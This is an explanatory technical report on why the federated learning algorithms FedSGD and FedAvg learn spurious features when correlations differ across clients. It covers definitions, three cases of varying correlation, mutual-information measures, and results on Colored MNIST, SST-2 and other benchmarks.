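# Why FedSGD and FedAvg fail when spurious correlations differ across clients

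## Federated learning, its two standard algorithms, and spurious features

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. The clients send model updates, but never their data, to a central server that coordinates the training. The two standard algorithms, FedSGD and FedAvg, work well enough for everyday use, but both can produce a model that relies on a misleading feature of the training data and then fails on a client whose data were not used in training.

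*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two main settings. In one, the clients are mobile devices, sometimes millions of them, each with a little data. Google trains next-word prediction for its phone keyboard this way. In the other, the clients are organisations, sometimes only two but more often dozens or hundreds. Many examples come from medicine. The 2026 overview *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes a 2022 study in which 71 institutions jointly improved a model that outlines brain tumours, raising its score on the standard measure of overlap by about 25%.

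For hospitals, the obstacles to copying all the data to one place and training there are mostly legal and administrative. According to the 2026 review *Clinical AI in Radiology*, American and European privacy rules do not forbid sharing patient data, but the safeguards and approvals take so much time that many institutions cannot or will not share it. Phone data is also sensitive. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, where they pointed out that phones hold everything their users type, including passwords.

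Keeping the data local does not guarantee privacy. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) warns that an attacker can sometimes infer personal information from the updates alone. It also notes that nobody can check one client's data against another's, a limitation that matters more for this report. An analyst with scans from two hospitals might notice that a certain type of scanner correlates with disease in one hospital and not in the other, but no one in a federation has both sets of scans.

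### FedSGD and FedAvg step by step

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model to the clients, each client computes a result from its own data and sends it back, and the server combines the results into a new model. In practice, only some clients take part in each round, but the formulas are simplest when all of them do.

Let w stand for the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. There are K clients. Client k holds nₖ examples, and N is the total over all clients. Write Fₖ(w) for the average loss on client k's examples, the loss being a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The quantity to minimise is the pooled loss:

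F(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/N) Fₖ(w)

A client with 300 of the 400 images has a weight of three quarters in the sum. Since Fₖ is an average over nₖ examples, the nₖ cancel, and F(w) is the average loss over all N examples, as if all the data were in a single file.

FedSGD, or federated gradient descent, lowers this loss by taking one step per round against the gradient. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small step the opposite way reduces it.

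1. The server sends the current weights wₜ to every client.
2. Each client computes the gradient of its own loss over all its data, gₖ = ∇Fₖ(wₜ), and sends it back.
3. The server steps along the weighted average: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/N) gₖ, where η sets the size of the step.

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the average in the third step equals ∇F(wₜ). When every client takes part, FedSGD therefore takes the same steps as gradient descent on the pooled data and learns the same model.

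FedSGD is slow because each round produces only one gradient step, and rounds are infrequent when the clients are phones that take part only while charging and on Wi-Fi, perhaps a few times a day. FedAvg, or federated averaging, has the clients do more computation between rounds.

1. The server sends wₜ to every client.
2. Each client makes a local copy, vₖ, and updates it several times on its own data: vₖ ← vₖ − η∇Fₖ(vₖ). Usually each of these local steps uses a small batch of examples and not the whole dataset.
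3. The clients send back their copies, and the server averages the weights: wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/N) vₖ.

A client with 600 examples that makes one pass over them in batches of 50 takes 12 local steps. If every client instead takes one step on all its examples, client k's copy becomes vₖ = wₜ − ηgₖ. The fractions nₖ/N add up to one, so the weighted average of these copies is wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/N) gₖ, which is the FedSGD update. FedSGD is therefore FedAvg with one full-batch local step. The two algorithms differ from the second local step onwards, because each client computes gradients at its own copy, and each copy moves towards its own client's optimum (client drift).

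*FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), one of the main works on this problem, gives the averaging formula with an extra division by the number of clients. With ten clients, that would shrink the model's weights tenfold in every round, so the extra division is presumably a mistake. The formula above, from McMahan and colleagues, divides only once.

Averaging the weights of neural networks might not produce a useful network, so McMahan and colleagues tested it on two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random weights. When they started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg restarts all clients from the same weights every round, and in the researchers' experiments it needed 10 to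 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD.

FedAvg is still in everyday use. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* reports a 2025 trial of it on brain scans at three clinical sites. Developers of large language models have also adopted its approach to save bandwidth. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the pre-training method DiLoCo back to FedAvg. In DiLoCo, separate groups of processors train independently for many steps before combining their changes.

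### Invariant and spurious features

FedSGD and FedAvg both aim only to minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the clients' pooled training data. This approach is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Under ERM, any regularity in the data is equally acceptable if it lowers this average.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the danger with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A network trained on these pictures can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

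The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same on every client, including new ones. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between clients, or between training and test. In *FedGen* (Venkateswaran, Isahagian and colleagues, 2022), the probability of each label given a feature X is approximately the same in all the data distributions when X is invariant, and differs between them when X is spurious.

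A spurious feature can still be very informative. Grass does predict cows in the training photographs, and a model that uses it makes fewer mistakes there. Invariant features, meanwhile, can be unreliable. Shape is invariant even if it gives the wrong label a quarter of the time, as long as that error rate is the same everywhere. The spurious feature may well be the better predictor on the training data, in which case ERM favors it.

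The same thing happens in hospitals, where more is at stake. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. They pooled the images, so the training was not federated, but it minimised an average loss in the same way. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

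Part of the explanation is that an X-ray shows signs of where it was taken, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. A second network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from the two training institutions. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

The drop in Indiana is hard to interpret by itself, because there were only 39 positive cases there and the hospitals had labelled their images differently. In a more convincing, controlled version of the experiment, Zech and colleagues resampled the training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions. The network then scored almost the same at the training hospitals (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). When they made pneumonia's prevalence 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other institution, the network scored 0.899 at the training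 hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital more predictive of the diagnosis therefore raised the network's score where it was trained and lowered it elsewhere.

The make of a scanner can be a spurious cue even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Other hospitals in a federation might own the same two makes but divide them differently between departments. The make of scanner would then predict pneumonia strongly in some hospitals, weakly in others, and perhaps in the opposite direction in some. Signs of infection in the lung would have the same relationship to pneumonia in every hospital.

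### Clients as separate sources of data

The cow example also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of feature apart. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one collection of photographs are on grass, compared with 90% in a second collection from another country. Arjovsky and colleagues call such collections environments. The difference between the percentages suggests that the background is unreliable, but it is visible only while the collections are kept separate. If the two collections are the same size and are mixed, only the overall figure of 85% remains. Researchers routinely shuffle their data like this before training, which discards the information about what varies from one source to the next.

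Federated data are not shuffled across clients. Each client collects its examples under its own conditions, so Gupta and colleagues propose treating each client as an environment. In their example, several hospitals collect mammograms. Differences in equipment and patients can create correlations specific to one hospital, but the features that reveal microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium, sometimes an early sign of breast cancer) stay the same. Real hospitals differ considerably. *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, from 2026, lists differences in scanner vendor, magnetic field strength, imaging protocol, resolution and patient demographics. It notes that its own experiments, which split one public dataset into artificial clients, do not fully reproduce these differences.

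*Every Client Is an Environment* (2026) still uses this idea. In its simulations, the strength of the spurious correlation on client k is c̄ + δrₖ, where c̄ is the average over all clients, δ is the size of the variation, and rₖ is either +1 or −1. This separates the part of the correlation that all clients share from the part that varies between them.

Treating each client as one environment is still a simplification. Venkateswaran and colleagues point out that one client's data may come from several distributions. The two departments at Mount Sinai are an example. When there are very many clients, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) prefer to work with clusters of clients in *Agnostic Federated Learning*.

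### New clients inside and outside the mixture

A federated model can perform worse on new data from the clients that trained it than on their training data, and worse still on data from clients that took no part in training. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) separates these two gaps and finds that the second is significant on six datasets. Most theory has dealt only with the first, according to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025).

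For spurious features, though, it is not enough to know that a client is new. What matters is how its data relate to those of the training clients. Standard training, as Mohri and colleagues observe, implicitly prepares the model for one particular blend of the clients, in which each counts in proportion to its data. There is little reason to expect that blend in use, if only because a phone's share of the training depends on when its owner charges it. They therefore ask for a model that does well on any mixture of the client distributions Dₖ:

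D_λ = Σₖ λₖDₖ, where no λₖ is negative and together they add up to one.

A model's loss on a mixture of the training clients' data is the average of its losses on each client, weighted by the client's share of the mixture, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst training client. For example, a model that errs on at most 15% of each training client's images errs on at most 15% of the images in any mixture of them.

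That guarantee does not extend to test data outside the range of possible mixtures. Any mixture of the two collections with 80% and 90% of their cows on grass will have between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass, so it cannot match a client in a dry country with 10%. If the two collections hold equal numbers of cows and camels, reaching 10% would require 8 parts of the first and *minus* 7 parts of the second (8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%), and a mixture cannot contain a negative share. Following *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), Gupta and colleagues call test domains within the range of possible mixtures interpolated and those outside it extrapolated.

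A client held out of training, such as a new hospital, may be close to some mixture of the training clients if it resembles them, but it may be far from every such mixture if it assigns its scanners the other way round. Work on robust federated learning still tends to assume the first, easier case. For example, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (November 2026) assumes that the true distribution is an unknown mixture of the clients' distributions.

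The failures are worst when a misleading feature is useful to every client but more reliable on some than on others. In the standard test, which uses coloured digits, accuracy falls from about 85% in training to about 10% on a new client where the colours have switched. The variation in colour's reliability across the training clients is evidence against relying on it, but FedSGD and FedAvg reduce that evidence to an average.

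## Three ways a spurious correlation can differ between clients

How much of that evidence remains after averaging depends on how the clients differ. Colour may predict the same labels on two clients but more reliably on one; it may predict opposite labels on them; or each client may have its own misleading feature.

Coloured digits make these possibilities easy to compare. Each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and the task is to predict whether the digit is below 5 (label 0) or not (label 1). Suppose green normally goes with label 0 and red with label 1. A client's flip rate, p, is the probability that one of its images breaks this pattern. At p = 0.1, predicting the label from this pattern is right 90% of the time. At p = 0.5, colour is useless for predicting the label. At p = 0.9, the pattern is right only 10% of the time, but the opposite pattern would be right 90% of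 the time.

### The three cases

In case (a), the same feature suggests the same label on every client, but with different strength. If one client has a flip rate of 0.2 and another 0.1, red suggests label 1 on both but is more reliable on the second. *Diversity-Driven Learning* (Németh, Fanì and colleagues, 2025) creates this case with Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. It divides the photographs among 30 clients. The background suggests the same type of bird on all 30, but its reliability varies. On each of 25 clients, the background doesn't match the bird in only 2 of about 160 photographs, while on one of the other five it doesn't match in 44 of 156.

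In case (b), the same feature correlates with the label in opposite directions on the two clients. The flip rates are 0.1 and 0.9, so red suggests label 1 on one client and label 0 on the other. *Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses digits of this kind, where red goes with the digit 0 in one environment and with the digit 1 in the other. In the bird example, a second client might have waterbirds that are mostly geese grazing in fields and landbirds that are mostly swallows hunting over lakes.

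In case (c), each client has a different spurious feature. Colour might predict the label on one client, the thickness of the pen stroke on another, and the position of a small white square on a third. *FuseFL* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who photographs birds in forests, and Bob, who photographs them by the sea. A model trained only on Alice's pictures may take trees as the sign of a bird, and one trained only on Bob's may take the sea. One of the paper's experiments divides a standard set of small photographs among five clients and adds label-dependent textures to only one client's images.

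*Every Client Is an Environment* simulates a correlation with strength c̄ + δ on some clients and c̄ − δ on the others. The two strengths have the same sign if the average c̄ is larger in magnitude than the variation δ, which is case (a), and opposite signs if δ is larger, which is case (b). For coloured digits, a natural measure of strength is 1 − 2p, where p is the flip rate. It runs from 1 (colour always agrees with the label) to −1 (it never does). Flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 give strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, so c̄ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, which is case (a). Flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.8 and −0.8, so c̄ = 0 and δ = 0.8, which is case (b).

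### Other differences between clients

Most research on differences between clients does not focus on spurious correlations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the standard list of ways clients' data can differ. It factors each client's distribution over inputs x and labels y as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y), and classifies differences by which factor varies.

In label skew, the class frequencies P(y) vary between clients. With digits, for instance, one client might have mostly 1s and another mostly 4s. This can greatly reduce FedAvg's accuracy even without a planted spurious feature. In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (Brännvall, 2026), FedAvg's accuracy on a ten-class photograph dataset fell from 73.5% to 17.2% as the number of client groups, each with its own classes, rose from 2 to 10. With ten groups, every client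 had a single class.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) differs between clients, but the rule P(y|x) that connects inputs to labels stays the same. For example, some people write with a thicker stroke or a stronger slant, but their 7s are still labeled 7. One shared model can be right for every client if it is flexible enough to handle all the styles.

In concept shift, P(y|x) varies between clients, so the same input can have different labels on different clients. In Brännvall's experiment, one group of clients classified digits as odd or even, while another classified them as low or high. No shared model can fit both groups unless it also receives information about the client. In a related test, two groups numbered the same ten classes of photographs differently. FedAvg reached 40.8%, compared with 79.5% for a separate model per group.

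Papers don't use these names consistently. Brännvall counts rotated images as covariate shift, while *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) calls them "concept shift on features". When P(x|y) varies, Tang and colleagues call it "concept shift", and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls it "concept drift". Checking which probability varies is safer than relying on the name.

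A spurious correlation can meet the definition of concept shift. Suppose that every client has 25% label noise, as in the standard benchmark, so the digit's shape indicates the wrong label for 25% of the images. Suppose also that labels are balanced and colour depends only on the label. The shape of a red 7 then gives odds of 3 to 1 for label 1. On a client with a flip rate of 0.1, the colour red gives odds of 9 to 1 for label 1, so the combined odds are 27 to 1 and the probability of label 1 is about 96%. On a client with a flip rate of 0.9, red gives odds of 9 to 1 for label 0, so the combined odds for label 1 are 3 to 9 and its probability is 25%.

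The two clients therefore disagree about the same image. But if the image is turned grey, the probability of label 1 is 75% on both. Nothing similar works for the clients that sort digits by different rules, because there is no part of the image whose removal would reconcile odd/even with low/high. In the three cases above, some informative feature remains on which all clients agree, and a shared model could rely on it. (If there were no label noise, shape would settle the label by itself, P(y|x) would be the same everywhere, and the difference in colours would count as covariate shift.)

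Deliberate poisoning is harder to recognise from the data. In a backdoor attack, a malicious participant adds a pattern to some training images so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen label. The resulting data can look exactly like case (c), and Tang and colleagues used backdoored samples to create their textures. Unlike an honest client, however, an attacker can choose the pattern, change it when someone notices, or send false updates that match no data. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini et al., 2024) therefore treats the share of adversarial clients and the differences between honest clients' data as two separate quantities when working out how far clients should collaborate.

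Excluding an attacker is sensible, but excluding an honest client may not be. If colour correlates with the label in one direction on fifteen clients and in the opposite direction on the sixteenth, the sixteenth looks like an outlier, but its data are also the best evidence that colour is unreliable. A defence that discards unusual updates could discard that evidence.

### Global and client-level measures

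Németh and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation in two ways, both based on a formula from *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how the mix of subgroups can shift between training and test data. Let Y be the label and A the attribute, such as colour or background. The formula is the normalised mutual information between them:

Δ = 2 I(Y; A) / (H(Y) + H(A))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A label that takes two values equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. I(Y; A) is the mutual information, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the label are removed by knowing the attribute. Δ is 0 when the attribute and the label are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

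The global value is Δ computed on all clients' pooled data. The client-level value is the unweighted average of the Δs computed on each client's data separately.

With equally large clients, balanced labels and the same flip rate for both labels, half the images are red, both entropies are 1 bit, and the formula reduces to

Δ = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In the example of case (a), flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.28 and 0.53, so the client-level value is about 0.40. The pooled data have a flip rate of 0.15, which gives a global value of about 0.39. In the example of case (b), flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.53 because colour is equally informative in either direction, so the client-level value is also 0.53. But the pooled flip rate is 0.5, so the global value is zero.

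| Clients' flip rates | Pooled flip rate | Global value | Client-level value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 on one client, 0.5 on four others | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The last row is a version of case (c) where colour predicts the label on one client and is random on the other four. If each of the other clients has its own equally strong spurious feature, each of those features will also score 0.02 globally. These scores are too low to look alarming, even though every client has a feature that predicts its labels with 90% accuracy.

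The gap between the two values matters because FedSGD minimises the pooled loss, so the global value measures the correlation FedSGD can use. When the two values are close, as in case (a), colour is still a strong predictor in the combined data. When the global value is much lower, as in case (b), the clients' correlations largely cancel when pooled. Colour still predicts the label within each client, however, so a model trained on any one client could learn to use it. This is a concern for FedAvg because its clients train alone between rounds.

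Correlations in real federations need not cancel exactly. In the coloured-digit dataset of Németh and colleagues, 15 of the 24 clients have a flip rate of 0.1, one has a flip rate of 0.9, and colour and label are unrelated on the other eight. The global value is 0.16 and the client-level value comes to about 0.35. The reversed client and the eight neutral ones weaken the correlation but do not remove it. In another of their datasets, 100 clients have computer-generated pictures of dogs on beaches and in snow. Eight clients have the correlation in one direction and eight in the other, and the global value is exactly zero.

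The global value can also be larger than the client-level value. Suppose colour and label are unrelated within each of two clients. On the first client, 90% of images have label 1 and 90% are red, while on the second both figures are 10%. The client-level value is zero, but in the pooled data colour agrees with the label 82% of the time, and the global value is 0.32. Roughly the same thing happened when Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. This example falls outside the three cases because neither client has a correlation of its own. The pooled correlation comes from label skew combined with a difference in appearance between the clients.

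Mutual information ignores the direction of a correlation, so clients with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 report the same value, and a server that receives only these values cannot tell case (a) from case (b). The client-level average can also hide a strong correlation on a few clients. In the dog pictures, the average is only about 0.07, although 16 of the clients score 0.45 each. Németh and colleagues designed their method for a single attribute with two values and leave multiple spurious attributes to future work, so it fits case (c) poorly, especially if a feature is absent from the other clients. For example, if a white square appears on only one client and its position predicts the label there, pooling the data adds no counterexamples to the few on that client.

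### When the correlation will always hold

Colour is arguably not spurious for a client with a flip rate of 0.1 whose future images will always come from the same source. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time and colour 90%, and colour is the better guide when the two disagree. A model for this client alone should therefore use colour. Preventing it from doing so would lower its accuracy by 15 percentage points with no benefit, because the source of the images won't change.

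For the client that never changes, colour is not spurious under the usual definitions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence that appears in development but not in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature more formally, as one that carries information about the target in training that the core feature lacks, but carries none in deployment. For this client, colour is as informative in deployment as it was in training.

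Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a problem. A model with access to every feature explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test problems, but only 23% after the researchers rescaled the problems in a way that made no difference to the algorithms. A model that used only features unaffected by the rescaling explained 45% in both cases. So the better choice depends on whether the model will be used on ordinary or rescaled problems.

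However, their definition is slightly too narrow for federated learning. On a new client with a flip rate of 0.9, colour still carries plenty of information about the label, but the correlation is reversed. A model that learned the original direction does worse there than on a client where colour is random. The broader definition, which counts a feature as spurious if its relation to the label changes, covers both correlations that vanish and correlations that reverse.

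A causal definition would give a different answer. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the brightness of the night and the range of the tides, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. The relationship is still stable, so someone predicting tides could reasonably use it. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined on the subject, only 12 relied on causality. The most common criterion, in 126 papers, was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data, but the papers rarely specified which data. The choice of data matters because no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. For example, even the correlation between a digit's shape and its label would fail on a client that had swapped the labels.

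Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the data on which the model will be used. If the model from the unchanging client is used at a client with a flip rate of 0.9, its colour rule is right for 10% of images instead of 90%. Colour is then spurious, although the original client's images have not changed.

The assumption that a client's data will never change is also a strong one. Wang and colleagues consider people who train a model on their phone in one place and then travel with it, for example with an augmented-reality app. The training images are the same whether or not the owner later travels, so we cannot tell from them whether colour will remain reliable. Other clients' data do not fully settle this either. *Causally Motivated Personalized Federated Invariant Learning with Shortcut-Averse Information-Theoretic Regularization* observes that features worth keeping for one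 client and features that will mislead it vary across clients in similar ways. But if a shared model must also work on held-out clients, colour is spurious whenever its relation to the label may differ there, however useful it is to the training clients.

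## The experiments in which test accuracy collapses

An experiment on spurious features has to specify the data on which the model will be used, and the standard benchmark uses a test client that reverses the colours. Gupta and colleagues ran FedSGD and FedAvg on this benchmark in 2022, and accuracy fell far below chance. Other researchers have found drops of various sizes with sentences, sensor readings and farm payments. Several of these experiments also include a version with pooled data, which helps show whether federation causes the drop.

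### The coloured-digit benchmark

The benchmark, Colored MNIST, is built from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for ordinary, pooled training, and Gupta and colleagues turned its environments into clients. The task is again to tell digits below 5 (label 0) from the rest (label 1). Each label is first flipped with a probability of 25%. The image then gets the colour that matches the resulting label (green for 0, red for 1), or the other colour with probability p, the flip rate.

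Colour is chosen after the label noise is added, so it depends on the noisy label. A 3 that receives the label 1 through this noise, for example, will usually be red. Colour therefore contains information about the label that the digit's shape lacks.

Two clients take part in training, each with half of MNIST's 60,000 training images. The test client has the 10,000 test images. The table gives the accuracy of two simple rules on each client.

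| Client | Images | Label noise | Flip rate | Colour-only rule | Shape-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training client 1 | 30,000 | 25% | 0.2 | 80% | 75% |
| Training client 2 | 30,000 | 25% | 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| Both training clients | 60,000 | 25% | 0.15 | 85% | 75% |
| Test client | 10,000 | 25% | 0.9 | 10% | 75% |

The colour-only rule predicts label 1 for red and 0 for green, so its accuracy is 1 − p. The shape-only rule predicts label 1 for digits 5 and above and is wrong only where label noise has changed the label.

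The two training clients are an example of case (a). Any mixture of the two has a flip rate between 0.1 and 0.2, and the test client's flip rate is outside that range.

Combining colour with shape would not make a model more accurate on the training clients than using colour alone. In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so when the two disagree, colour is more often right. The best possible rule therefore always follows colour, and no rule can be expected to score more than 85% on new images from the training clients.

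### Accuracy far below chance

FedSGD scored 84.88% on the training clients and 10.45% on the test client. FedAvg scored 84.45% and 12.52%. These scores are close to the 85% and 10% that the colour-only rule would get, and far from the 75% that using shape would give.

A score of 10% is much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. To be wrong on 90% of the images, a model must have learned to use a feature that is strongly related to the label on the test client, but in the opposite direction from training. Only colour fits that description, since even a rule that got every shape backwards would be right 25% of the time.

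The scores are enough to estimate how often FedSGD's model agrees with the colour rule. The colour rule is wrong on about 90% of the test images and the model on 89.55%, so both are wrong on at least about 80%. Because there are only two labels, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. The model therefore agrees with the colour rule on at least about 80% of the test images, and probably on nearly all of them.

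The networks could learn shape, but they relied on colour when it was available. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on greyscale versions of the images, it scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% limit.

The size of the collapse depends partly on the experimenters' choice of test client. On a client with a flip rate of 0.5, the colour rule would score 50%. At 0.25 it would be as accurate as the shape rule, and below that it would be more accurate. The test score of 10% shows which feature the model uses, but it does not predict how much accuracy a federated model would lose at a typical new hospital.

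### Clothes, photographs and simple shapes

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other sets of images, with the same label noise and flip rates.

- Colored Fashion MNIST has red and green pictures of clothing and footwear, and the model has to tell the two apart.
- Spurious CIFAR10 has small photographs of vehicles and animals. The spurious feature is a black patch of 5 × 5 pixels, which appears in the top left corner for one label and the top right for the other.
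- Colored dSprites has computer-generated shapes in red and green, and the task is to distinguish circles from squares.

The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Dataset | FedSGD, training | FedSGD, test | FedAvg, training | FedAvg, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 84.88 ± 0.16 | 10.45 ± 0.60 | 84.45 ± 2.69 | 12.52 ± 4.34 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 83.49 ± 1.22 | 20.13 ± 8.06 | 86.23 ± 0.63 | 13.33 ± 2.07 |
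| Spurious CIFAR10 | 84.79 ± 0.17 | 12.57 ± 0.55 | 85.41 ± 1.45 | 13.11 ± 1.82 |
| Colored dSprites | 99.15 ± 1.10 | 24.12 ± 2.00 | 99.21 ± 1.35 | 22.56 ± 2.34 |

The misleading feature in the CIFAR10 experiment is a position rather than a colour. The failure is almost the same, so it does not depend on anything specific to colour.

Two of the FedSGD results probably do not come from federated runs. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which shares an author with the federated paper, reports the same average scores, 84.88% and 10.45%, for pooled training on Colored MNIST. It also reports the FedSGD scores for Colored Fashion MNIST, with identical standard deviations, but as the pooled result for a different dataset that uses patches of noise instead of colour. Its pooled scores for Colored Fashion MNIST are 83.17% and 22.46%.

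Reusing pooled scores for FedSGD is defensible in principle, because FedSGD takes the same steps as pooled gradient descent when every client participates. The mismatched dataset looks like a mistake, but it makes little difference to the result. The FedAvg columns are still better evidence of what happens in a federated run.

Networks memorising the labels of individual training images could explain the dSprites scores. No general rule can reach 99% accuracy when a quarter of the labels are noise and colour predicts the label correctly only 85% of the time. FedProx and FedBN, two variants of FedAvg, also exceeded 99% training accuracy on Colored MNIST but did poorly in the test.

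Memorising could also explain why the dSprites test scores are above 10%. A network that gave each test image the label of a random training image with the same shape and colour would score about 33% on the test client, because it would follow colour less strictly than the colour rule does. The reported 23% to 24% lies between that score and the colour rule's 10%. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, however, pooled training on Colored dSprites gave 85.01% training accuracy and 9.97% test accuracy, almost exactly what the colour rule predicts. The federated runs may have trained for longer, or the two datasets may differ in a way the papers don't describe.

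Gupta and colleagues also looked for the feature directly using LIME, which fits a simple, interpretable model to a network's behaviour around a single image and highlights the parts that influenced the prediction. According to their text, FedAvg's model used only the background, while the model trained with their own method used the digit's strokes and edges along with some background pixels. This is weak evidence because it concerns one image and the figure's caption assigns the two pictures to the opposite methods. The test scores are much stronger evidence of which feature the model used.

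### The earlier finding from 2021

Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021) had already shown the collapse in federated training in *Towards Causal Federated Learning for Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*. They used two clients with only 2,000 coloured digits each. Colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. FedAvg's accuracy was 80.3% on the training images and 11% on the test images. They trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, so the failure is not limited to the simpler networks used in the other experiments. They report no standard deviations, which would have been useful with so few images.

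In the other two datasets, the clients held digits or pictures of clothing rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees, and the test images were rotated by 75 or 90 degrees. The test data were again outside the range of the training data, but the angle did not predict the label. FedAvg's accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 82.7% on the digits and from 81.4% to 72% on the clothing, whereas it fell below chance when the training data contained a misleading feature.

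### Punctuation, phones and farm payments

Venkateswaran and colleagues found the same failure in text. They took SST-2, a dataset of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and added a full stop or an exclamation mark to each sentence as a separate input. The mark matched the sentiment in 80% of cases in one training distribution, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. They divided the 67,350 training sentences among 100 clients. FedAvg's accuracy was 83.3% in training and 9.6% in the test.

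The punctuation experiment also included a control, which the image experiments of Gupta and colleagues lack. FedAvg ran on the same data without the spurious punctuation and scored 66.6% in training and 62.5% in the test. With the algorithm unchanged, adding the punctuation therefore raised training accuracy by about 17 percentage points and lowered test accuracy by about 53.

They planted a misleading feature in four other datasets as well:

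- AG News contains news articles in four categories, each with its own punctuation mark.
- HAR contains phone sensor readings from 30 people doing six activities, with the model of phone as the misleading feature.
- Water Quality contains measurements from American cities, with humidity as a misleading sign of contamination.
- BPIC 2018 contains German farmers' applications for European payments. The task is to distinguish two variants of the administrative process, and the size of the farm is the misleading feature.

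In the table, each cell gives training accuracy followed by test accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Pooled training (ERM) | FedAvg without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.3 / 9.6 | 85.6 / 9.6 | 66.6 / 62.5 |
| AG News | 91.5 / 61.3 | 92.3 / 63.4 | 82.1 / 82.8 |
| HAR | 98.0 / 70.1 | 98.1 / 73.2 | 93.0 / 89.9 |
| Water Quality | 89.3 / 63.8 | 88.7 / 65.3 | 74.9 / 88.1 |
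| BPIC 2018 | 77.1 / 71.7 | 77.1 / 73.7 | 78.0 / 88.7 |

The drops on these four datasets are milder, and no score falls below 60%, probably because their invariant features are better. Without the planted feature, test accuracy is between 83% and 90%, compared with 62.5% for SST-2. A network can use both features when both are informative. On AG News, for example, FedAvg reached 91.5% in training, which is higher than the accuracy from the text alone (82.1%) or the punctuation alone (80% to 90%). When the punctuation is then misleading, the model can still classify many examples correctly from the text.

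The difference between training and test accuracy can understate the damage. On BPIC 2018, FedAvg's accuracy fell by only 5.4 points from training to test, but the control's rose from 78.0% to 88.7%, presumably because the test applications, which came from a different department, were easier. Compared with the control, FedAvg lost 17 points. By the same measure, it lost about 20 points on HAR, 22 on AG News and 24 on Water Quality.

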